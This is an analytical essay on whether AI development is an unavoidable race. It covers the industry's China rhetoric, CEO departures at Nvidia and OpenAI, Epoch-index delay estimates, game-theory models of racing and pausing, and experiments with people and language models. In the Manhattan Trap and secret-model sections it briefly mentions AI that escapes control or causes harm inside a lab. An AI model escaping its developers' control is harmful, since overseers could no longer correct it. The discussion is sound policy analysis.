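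Companies have cited competition with China to seek government money and oppose regulation. According to Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

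It's much harder to show that the language works. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it singled out large models instead of risky uses. In 2025, supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws ran advertisements about not letting China get ahead, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban.

There is some thin evidence that American talk of an AI race has an effect in China. Transformer reports that the American AI Action Plan came out during a conference in Shanghai, and that a Chinese participant said its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. A literature review by He and Heeks on an "AI cold war" found critics arguing that such talk leads to self-reinforcing militarisation, but this is an argument rather than a measured effect.

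### Useful to the speaker, and possibly true

An executive can gain from predicting rapid progress in AI and still be right, just as a company that sells smoke alarms profits from warning people about fires, which do happen.

Events since 2025 have supported such predictions. AI Now cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. It also dismissed FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, as a narrow measure. The best score on the test's hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 it was 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). AI Now can still argue the test is narrow, but the companies were clearly doing more than marketing.

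Whether AI will soon be extremely capable is a different question from whether anyone could slow it down. Grace, Lovely and Borretti all take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously but deny that it is inevitable. O'Sullivan and AI Now tend to treat the claims that AI will soon be extremely capable and that nobody can slow it down as parts of one sales pitch. This weakens their case, because rapid progress then seems to refute it, even though such progress isn't evidence that a law couldn't have slowed AI down.

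The companies' lobbying is more revealing, because they would have little reason to spend $100 million electing politicians who will regulate AI lightly if governments couldn't affect how fast it arrives. Rules that slowed every American lab would probably slow the frontier as well, since American labs are in front and Chinese labs have far fewer chips. This weakens the argument a company could make that strict rules would slow only American labs and leave China free to race ahead.

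Supporters of the two arguments disagree most about warnings of extinction. Grace wants more people to hear them, since anyone who believes them has a reason to wait. AI Now thinks they have sped the industry up by making AI sound all-powerful and a race with China seem urgent. Both effects are plausible, because a warning that AI could end the world also suggests how powerful it might be. Elon Musk warned about an AI apocalypse and then founded a company to build AI. Voters with the same fears can't start an AI company, and are more likely to support a law.

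## What changes when one leader or one company drops out

If competition sets the pace of AI, replacing a chief executive should change little, and rivals would soon build whatever a closed lab would have built. If individuals set the pace, losing one of them should change orders, budgets or the models themselves.

There are few cases to learn from. The most recent is Nvidia, which lost its chief executive for eleven days in November 2026. In each case, a leader's influence is the difference between what they did and what their most likely replacement would have done. A brilliant chief executive can make a company much richer without making AI arrive any sooner, if rivals would otherwise have done the same work. Nobody can observe what a replacement would have done, so the best evidence is often what similar companies did at the time.

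### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's president, chief executive and director on 12 November, 33 years after he co-founded the company. Nvidia made Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, interim chief executive and said it expected customer commitments and product plans to continue without interruption. Five days later, the board's new chair said the board did not intend to bring Huang back. But on 23 November, a day after President Trump called for his return, the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Unlike Zuckerberg, Huang couldn't have outvoted shareholders who wanted him gone, since he held only about 3.6% of the company, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*.

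Eleven days is too short to see much effect, because Nvidia's customers plan their purchases far ahead. On 17 November, Kress announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier, but that quarter ended on 25 October, when Huang was still in charge.

Her forecasts are slightly better evidence. Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter and raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from about 70% to 75%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). These forecasts gave no sign that customers were cancelling orders. A company trying to calm its investors has a reason to sound confident, but it would suffer later if it missed its forecast. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, concludes that Nvidia can carry out its plans without its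 founder but hasn't shown who would make new ones. The company has already set out its chips through 2028 and has supply agreements through the end of the decade, so a poor successor could do a lot of damage before it appeared in the sales figures.

Nvidia's investments in its own customers were more likely to change quickly. It puts money into neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips and often carry heavy debts. AsiaOne's *'Business as usual'* (2026), a Reuters report, says some investors feared that Nvidia would pull back from them without Huang, and that Kress was known for standing up to him over risky financing deals. Nvidia's neocloud investments had already fallen from $36 billion to $32 billion before he left. Kress said the policy hadn't changed, but she also promised to be "disciplined in how we commit capital", which could have meant fewer deals or could have been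 a routine statement for a finance chief. If she had stayed for two years, the effect of the change in leader would probably have appeared first in these investments.

Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments of older Hopper chips to China. Those shipments had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of revenue, according to *Nvidia's earnings boom meets a governance test* (Estrada, 2026). Washington had tightened its export rules the day before, so Huang might well have had to make the same announcement.

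Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which buy the chips, had given their spending plans in late October and normally update them about three months later. It's therefore too early to see any effect on their budgets, and after such a short absence there may be none.

### Was Huang worth a trillion dollars?

Investors reacted far more strongly than customers did. In the table, the prices marked "about" follow from the reported daily changes.

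| Date in November 2026 | What happened | Nvidia's closing share price |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Last day before the resignation | About $174 |
| 12 | Huang resigned | $166.19 |
| 19 | Two days after the results | About $146 |
| 20 | Reuters reported an accounting inquiry | $125.53 |
| 23 | Huang returned | About $165 |

Nvidia lost more than $1 trillion of its market value while Huang was away and regained most of it on the day he returned. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, treats the rebound as the market's estimate of what he is worth.

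That estimate is probably much too high. Nvidia's shares fell by $48, but only about $7.50 of that came on the day he resigned. About $20 came on 20 November, after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, was examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, adds that the shares had by then fallen for seven weeks in a row, so the slide began well before he left. But some investors had seen his exit coming. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia had already lost roughly $600 billion in the days before it, while his position was in doubt.

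The 31% jump on his return is harder to explain away. Some of it may have been relief that the president was publicly on Nvidia's side. The market also rose that day, with the Nasdaq up about 7% at one point, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Nvidia surges 30% after Jensen Huang reinstated as CEO*, though Nvidia is large enough to have caused part of that rise. Investors may also have disliked not knowing who would run the company, which still has no named successor. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that an heir chosen ten years ago would be "precisely the wrong person today", as Phillips (2026) reports in *It Would Be Precisely the Wrong Person Today*.

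Even if Huang is worth $1 trillion to Nvidia's shareholders, AI might not arrive any later without him. If Google and AMD sold the chips that Nvidia would have sold, Nvidia's shareholders would lose a lot of money, but the labs would still have nearly as much compute.

### Sam Altman's five days

Kress shared Huang's goals, telling investors, "Our ambition will not change." Replacing a leader with someone who wanted to go slower would better test whether individuals matter, and OpenAI nearly did this in 2023.

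OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. By the following Tuesday night, when the company agreed to take him back, the board had appointed two interim chief executives. The second, Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch, had written two months earlier that if AI was moving at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2.

He never got the chance to try. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft had offered Altman a new research group and, according to the letter, had jobs for all of them. Many believed in Altman, but they also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

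If the board had held firm, most of the researchers would probably have continued similar work at Microsoft, which already supplied their compute and had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. The move might have delayed them by a few months. Some would have gone to Google or Anthropic instead, and some who signed the letter might have stayed at OpenAI.

This is good evidence that a board can't slow a lab down just by changing its chief executive, at least when a rich company is ready to hire the staff. It's much weaker evidence that anyone could have done Altman's job. Fourteen months after his return, he announced the $500 billion Stargate plan, which Shear is very unlikely to have proposed. Another chief executive might have raised much less, leaving more money and chips for OpenAI's rivals.

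Altman and Huang both returned because people who depended on them wanted them back. That suggests they mattered a great deal to their companies, but they returned before anyone could see how the companies would do without them.

### Why Microsoft backed OpenAI

A large new investment can matter more than a departure, because there may be nobody else about to make it. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which gave a small lab access to one of the world's largest cloud businesses.

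Emails made public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google show why Microsoft wanted a deal with OpenAI. On 12 June 2019, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates about OpenAI. He admitted that he had dismissed the leading labs while they were competing to play games, but he became "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of BERT, a Google language model, even though Google had published the design. Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal.

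Fear of Google drove Microsoft to invest in OpenAI in 2019, as the competitive view predicts. Amazon had the same rival and an even bigger cloud business, so it also had a reason to act, but it made no comparable investment in an AI lab until it backed Anthropic in 2023.

Without Microsoft, OpenAI could probably still have made GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Outside estimates put the cost of the final training run at around $5 million, which OpenAI could have raised elsewhere. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and in 2022, before ChatGPT had shown that the public would pay for such a model, few investors would have provided that much. Perhaps Amazon would have, but otherwise OpenAI might have fallen behind Google.

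Google's record is the best guide to what would have happened without Microsoft's money. By the end of 2020, DeepMind had trained Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3, but did not announce it for a year. Google was also slow to release its capable chatbot, LaMDA. This suggests that similar models would have existed at nearly the same time, but that the commercial race over them might have started a year or more later. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind's researchers had already seen GPT-3 when they trained Gopher.

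Nadella thought he had changed what Google did. After Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine in February 2023, he said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." He may have overstated his influence. Google's internal plans for LaMDA from before ChatGPT's release would be better evidence than anything Microsoft wrote, because they would show how soon Google meant to act on its own.

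### Zuckerberg's change of course in 2025

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models that disappointed many developers. Zuckerberg responded by paying $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. He also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. Meta's capital spending rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend about twice that in 2026.

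It's easy to imagine another chief executive of Meta spending half as much. Apple is the most useful comparison because, like Meta, it is a very rich consumer technology company whose own AI had disappointed people. It spent less than $13 billion on all its capital projects in its 2025 financial year, and in January 2026 it agreed to build its AI on Google's models. Investors haven't punished it. Mawson (2026), in *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket*, notes that Nvidia was still worth over $1 trillion less than Apple after the rebound in November. Meta relies on AI far more than Apple does, to choose posts and target advertisements, so another chief executive would still have bought a lot of chips.

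That would have cut Meta's 2026 spending by about $70 billion, or 7% of what TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend. At its recent rate, the world's AI computing capacity grows by 7% in about three weeks. The delay would probably have been even shorter, because chips and memory are scarce and other companies would have bought much of what Meta left. Similarly, the researchers Zuckerberg hired were already working on AI for his rivals, and hiring them away may even have slowed those rivals for a while.

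His indirect influence may have been greater, because when one company offers enormous salaries and doubles its budget, others may feel they have to respond. Their published budgets don't show whether they were responding to Meta or to their own customers. Internal budget papers that mentioned Meta would help show which it was.

Zuckerberg may matter more than most chief executives. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so a change in growth afterwards is more likely to result from losing the leader. They found clear effects on growth when autocrats died, but not when democratic leaders did. The finding may not apply to companies, but Zuckerberg is closer to an autocrat than Nadella is, because nobody can outvote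 him.

### How far behind is the next company?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, can be used to estimate roughly how long frontier progress would be delayed if a whole company dropped out. The index is based on the assumption that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Both are estimated from a large set of results, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

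*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI had found in September that the record was rising by about 14 points a year. If Anthropic had dropped out just before releasing Fable 5.2, and everyone else had carried on from the old record at the usual rate, the delay would have been

(174 − 169) / 14 ≈ 0.36 years, or about four months.

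The delay would probably have been much shorter than four months. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by 17 November Epoch AI had reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Without Anthropic, the best public model would therefore have reached about the same level eight days later. Four months is still a reasonable guess for someone who can't see what rivals are about to release. Each point on the index corresponds to nearly four weeks, so small errors in the scores affect the estimate, but they are unlikely to turn a delay of months into one of years.

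The delay is longer if several companies drop out together, because it depends on how far behind the best remaining lab is. If every American lab dropped out, the delay would be six to nine months, going by the usual estimates of how far China is behind the frontier. That is surely too low, because Chinese labs would lose the American models they learn from and have far less compute than the American labs.

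### Reasons the delay could be longer or shorter

The estimate assumes that rivals would keep up their pace after the leader had gone, but they might slow down. If the record rose by 10 points a year without Anthropic instead of 14, it would be 13 points lower after two years, with 5 points lost at the start and 8 lost to the slower pace. That is about eleven months of progress at the old rate, and the gap would keep growing. A small change in how hard the others work can therefore matter more than the leader's head start. But OpenAI and Google would still be competing with each other, so they might not slow down much.

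A lab that drops out is also more likely to slow AI down if it stays in business and keeps its staff and chips. If Anthropic closed, its researchers would take their knowledge to other labs, and Amazon and Google would rent its compute to someone else. At the end of 2025, taking over all of Anthropic's compute would have given OpenAI 68% more. The frontier might then move faster than before. If Anthropic instead stopped training larger models but kept its staff and chips for other work, such as safety research, rivals would gain much less.

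The leader's results help its followers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the method to itself. Four months later, DeepSeek published a model with similar results and explained how it had trained it. DeepSeek might have reached those results anyway, but it's much easier to commit money and people to an idea once someone has shown that it works. Losing the leader could therefore delay progress by more than its lead over the next company, because part of that company's progress came from following it. This matters less when two labs are nearly level, as they were in November 2026, since either could still learn from the other.

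The index also leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI both have stronger ones, and the gap between those could be larger, or the company that trails on the index could even be ahead.

A supplier would be harder to replace than a lab. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, the labs would immediately lose most of their new compute, and Google, Amazon and AMD couldn't make up the difference for some time. They probably could within a few years, because TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, along with most of its rivals', and could give those rivals the capacity that Nvidia no longer needed. If TSMC stopped production, its customers would have no comparable manufacturer to turn to, and a new factory for the most advanced chips takes years to build.

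## What models and experiments say about racing

How much a company slows AI down by holding back depends largely on how its rivals respond. Researchers can't observe how 2026 would have gone if Anthropic or Meta had been more cautious, so they study simplified races. Some have calculated what sensible players would do if racing could end in disaster. In more recent experiments, people and language models have played such a race.

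### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that later papers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. The model has four main quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- s is the safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk).
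- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of safety precautions, s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. When the maximum possible capability, µ, is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by reducing its safety precautions.

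Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Every team then faces the same choice and has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

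s = µ / (en)

If µ is at least en, the teams take every precaution. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The formula shows why more teams and greater enmity are dangerous. When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to care how safe its own victory would be. Greater enmity means a team gains more by stopping a rival from winning.

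What the teams know also matters. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

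In this model, development is always safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak will take risks with safety, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When every team knows the ranking, the leader can be careful if it is far ahead, but will neglect safety to stay in front if a rival is close.

Knowing rivals' capabilities as well as one's own can raise or lower the risk of disaster. It lowers the risk in the last two rows of the table, but when µ is 2 and enmity is 1, it raises the risk with two teams from 33% to 42%.

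Adding teams usually raises the risk, but there is an exception here too. If each team knows only its own capability, with µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

The model's most questionable assumption is that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone would consider a disaster far worse than losing. The teams in the model also can't agree to stop, so it can show how careful they will be during a race but not whether they would rather call it off.

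### How the assumed risk changes the game

In the next example, two developers each choose to race or pause. A developer gets 100 for winning, 20 for losing and 70 if both pause. In a disaster, both get 0. If only one races, the probability of disaster is q, and otherwise the one that races wins. If both race, the probability of disaster is p, and otherwise each is equally likely to win.

| Risk if one races (q) | Risk if both race (p) | Rival pauses: race or pause | Rival races: race or pause | Result |
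|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90 or 70 | 30 or 18 | Racing is dominant |
| 35% | 50% | 65 or 70 | 30 or 13 | Trust dilemma |
| 35% | 85% | 65 or 70 | 9 or 13 | Pausing is dominant |

If the risk of disaster is 10% with one racer and 50% with two, a lone racer can expect 100 × 0.9 = 90, which beats the 70 from a joint pause. Two racers get an average of 60 each if they avoid disaster, so each can expect 60 × 0.5 = 30, which beats the 18 from pausing while the rival races. Both therefore race and can expect 30 each, although each would have got 70 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game about two companies' spending.

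If the risk from one developer racing alone rises to 35%, racing is no longer the better choice when the rival has paused, so each developer would pause if it trusted the other to pause. If the risk from both racing also rises, to 85%, pausing is better whatever the rival does, so neither needs to trust the other.

Two people can agree about everything except the size of the risk and still disagree about whether competition leaves any choice. One developer's lower estimate of the risk can also lead a more cautious developer to race. Suppose one developer puts the lone racer's risk at 35% and the other puts it at 10%, while both think it would be 50% if they both raced. The optimist will race whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist knows this and races too, because the expected payoff is then 30 from racing and 13 from holding back.

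With these payoffs, the game is a trust dilemma only if the risk of disaster from a lone racer is above 30%. As in Grace's game, that threshold falls if a disaster is much worse than losing. It would be 2.7% if a disaster were worth −1,000 instead of 0. Whether to race against a rival that was already racing would depend on how much risk a second racer added. If one racer brought a 3% risk, the other would do better to join in only if the total risk stayed below about 6.7%.

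### Is superintelligence a trust dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States and China face a trust dilemma over superintelligence, not a prisoner's dilemma. It starts from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

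They then argue that anyone who believes these things should be afraid of a race. As Rendall and colleagues also warn, the rival might attack before the AI was finished, and an AI that escaped control would endanger the country that built it. Even if the AI stayed under control, the people in charge could use it against their opponents at home, which would probably end liberal democracy.

They also think a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals would have time to catch up or interfere if progress were gradual. But a sudden leap would also leave the least time to learn how to control the AI, so they consider racing most dangerous in the same scenario where winning would matter most.

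This is a good reply to someone who wants to race because superintelligence would be all-powerful. But the argument about losing control mostly concerns how bad that would be, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is. A president who thought the chance was one in a thousand could accept that argument and still race. Fear of war might stop him, but only if he thought the rival would attack. The danger to democracy would also deter leaders less if they expected to control the AI themselves.

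Rendall and colleagues add that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. That fits the example with a 10% risk, where each side races despite knowing that, if both race, a disaster is as likely as not.

### When a moratorium is in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster would have to be for two countries to stop racing. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the paper includes its formulas, so anyone can try other numbers.

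Each country either races, with a 15% chance that its AI causes a disaster if it wins, or pauses, with no such risk. Pausing makes it less likely to win but doesn't rule it out. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C. If the countries are equally capable, each prefers to pause when the other pauses if

C ≥ W × (1 − exp(−B)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

and prefers to pause even when the other races if

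C ≥ sW × (exp(B) − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.

Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids disaster, which is 85%, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much racing improves a country's chances. A larger σ means the outcome depends more on luck or on unknown facts about the technology.

If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, both countries race when a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. When it is between 1.6 and about 8.9 times as bad, they are in a trust dilemma, and above that each pauses regardless of what the other does.

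Both thresholds fall if losing is less painful or the outcome is less certain. They are about 0.8 and 5.9 when W is 0.7, and about 0.8 and 2.2 when W is back at 1 and σ is 0.2. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, a joint pause would need C to be at least 2.9.

If both countries believed that the disaster would be human extinction, almost any reasonable value they put on it would be far above 8.9, and both would stop without an agreement. They haven't stopped, which suggests that their leaders think the risk is much smaller than 15%, think superintelligence is too far away to worry about, or aren't weighing the national interest in this way at all.

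The results differ when one country is ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. The leader would then pause, even against a racing rival, once C reached about 1.4. The country behind would join the pause only if C were about 3.6 or more, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Between those values only the leader pauses, as many people in Washington fear would happen with China. In the model, the leader still does better by pausing, since it would probably win anyway and its own AI would then be safe.

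Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the spread of government AI safety institutes. This argument is the least convincing part of the paper. Much of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Public concern affects the game only if it changes what the people in charge believe or what voters will let them do.

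### How companies could cooperate for years

A model with a single choice between racing and pausing leaves out companies' ability to watch each other and change their minds. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-seeking firms that can each choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time.

In this model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's AI is ahead of safety research. Once either firm's AI gets ahead, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at a rate of α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate of β for each unit of its rival's. Pacing means moving only as fast as safety research does.

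Let λ be the yearly risk of disaster while the firms are racing. In the simplest version, where this risk is constant, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but unconditional racing can't.

For example, suppose that a firm at top speed adds 20% a year to its own profits and takes 10% off its rival's, and that safety research moves at half that speed. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both slow to the speed of safety research. Because racing adds five percentage points of growth, both firms prefer racing together to slowing together if it carries a risk of disaster below 5% a year.

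A firm whose rival will race whatever happens has more to lose by slowing down, because it gives up ten points of growth and gets nothing in return. It will keep racing at any risk up to 10% a year. Between 5% and 10%, both firms would be better off if they both paced, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that briefly slows down against a rival that keeps racing regardless ends up about 1.5% worse off.

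The firms can escape this trap without a contract or a law if each holds back for as long as the other always has. If either speeds up, both race from then on. A firm that sped up first would gain a lead but lose the safe future that both could expect. The threat to race is believable because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races.

Faster safety research also makes cooperation easier, because pacing then means giving up less growth. In the example, if safety research moved at 80% of top speed, the two limits would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%.

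### Secret models and two kinds of information

This arrangement depends on firms noticing when a rival speeds up. AI labs usually have unreleased models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it. A firm can then race in secret until the delay is over. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can never close, which makes cheating more attractive.

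Secrecy does the most damage when the risk of disaster is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. In the same example, if firms discount future profits at 15% a year and the risk is 5.5% a year, pacing survives only if the delay is no longer than about a year. If the risk is 7%, pacing survives a delay of more than four and a half years.

The model probably understates the problem, because it treats an AI as harmless and useless until its release. In reality, a lab could use a secret AI to speed up its research, and that AI could also cause harm inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, follow their internal progress.

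That advice seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about capabilities tends to raise the risk. Teams in their older model choose only once, and knowing that a rival is close makes them cut corners. The newer model has firms choose repeatedly, so they can punish a rival they see speeding up. A real inspection would probably have both effects, because it would reassure labs that nobody was cheating but might also show one of them that it was losing.

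*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also considers two companies that can't restart once they have stopped. When the risk is high compared with profits, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they can't monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first, and both may race for longer than either wants.

### What the models leave out

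Most of these papers model two players because two are easier to analyse than five. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes that the players are identical and that understanding of safety improves at a fixed rate, however much they spend on it. Fudenberg and Koh make a similar assumption about safety research. If a pause gave researchers better tools or more staff, pacing would be more attractive than their model implies.

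Restraint usually gets harder as more developers join a race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues modelled such a race and found that regulation was necessary in more situations as the group grew, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. If each developer had a 20% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe developer would be 36% in a group of two and 67% in a group of five.

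Fudenberg and Koh leave out the cost of development, a strange omission for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Including it would make pacing more attractive, since a firm that slows down also saves money. They also measure a disaster only by its effect on profits. Executives who cared about other people, or about their own lives, would have more reason to hold back.

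All of these models show what would follow from certain beliefs and payoffs. They can't show whether anyone behaves that way.

### People in a small race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to take part in a simulated AI race online. Each person ran an imaginary company and competed against one other person. The researchers recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338.

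In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned an extra 1.4 units of play money, whatever the rival did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players didn't know which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

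The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

Fernández Domingos and Han planned to compare maximum risks of 60% and 90%, expecting more caution at 90%. They added a group with a 10% maximum after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted.

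| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices (from round 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The planned comparison showed no effect of the higher risk. The participants' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers recruited that group after the others, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups could easily have been due to chance.

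One reason for the lack of an effect may be that the game rewarded even a tiny lead. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, it wins the whole prize and gets about 99 units on average, since its risk of a setback is only 10% even when the maximum risk is 90%. A player could therefore profit from a little unsafe development in every group, and a higher maximum risk mainly reduced the payoff from choosing Unsafe all the time.

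### Did falling behind make people reckless?

After their planned tests found nothing, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe just after their rival did. In the fullest version of the main analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice, for someone who had just played Safe and was in an average position. In a separate analysis that allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

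The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its data support. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the result was only just statistically significant and was no longer significant when the researchers left out first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead chose it again slightly more often. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

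Together, the factors in the main analysis explained only a small part of why people chose as they did. The researchers found these patterns after looking at the data, so they still need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The patterns are plausible, though, and resemble behavior in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where many people copy their opponent's last move.

### The same race with language models

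In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the race, each against copies of itself. The team, which included both of the original experimenters, also re-analysed the human data and got almost exactly the same results. This confirms the calculations but isn't a second test on people.

The models differed widely. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to humans at 54%, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

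Each model was also much more uniform than the human group. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play, which covered about 87% of the players' records. Humans showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The original researchers' theoretical model predicted a similar drop in Unsafe play, from 99% to 2%, but people were far less sensitive to the risk.

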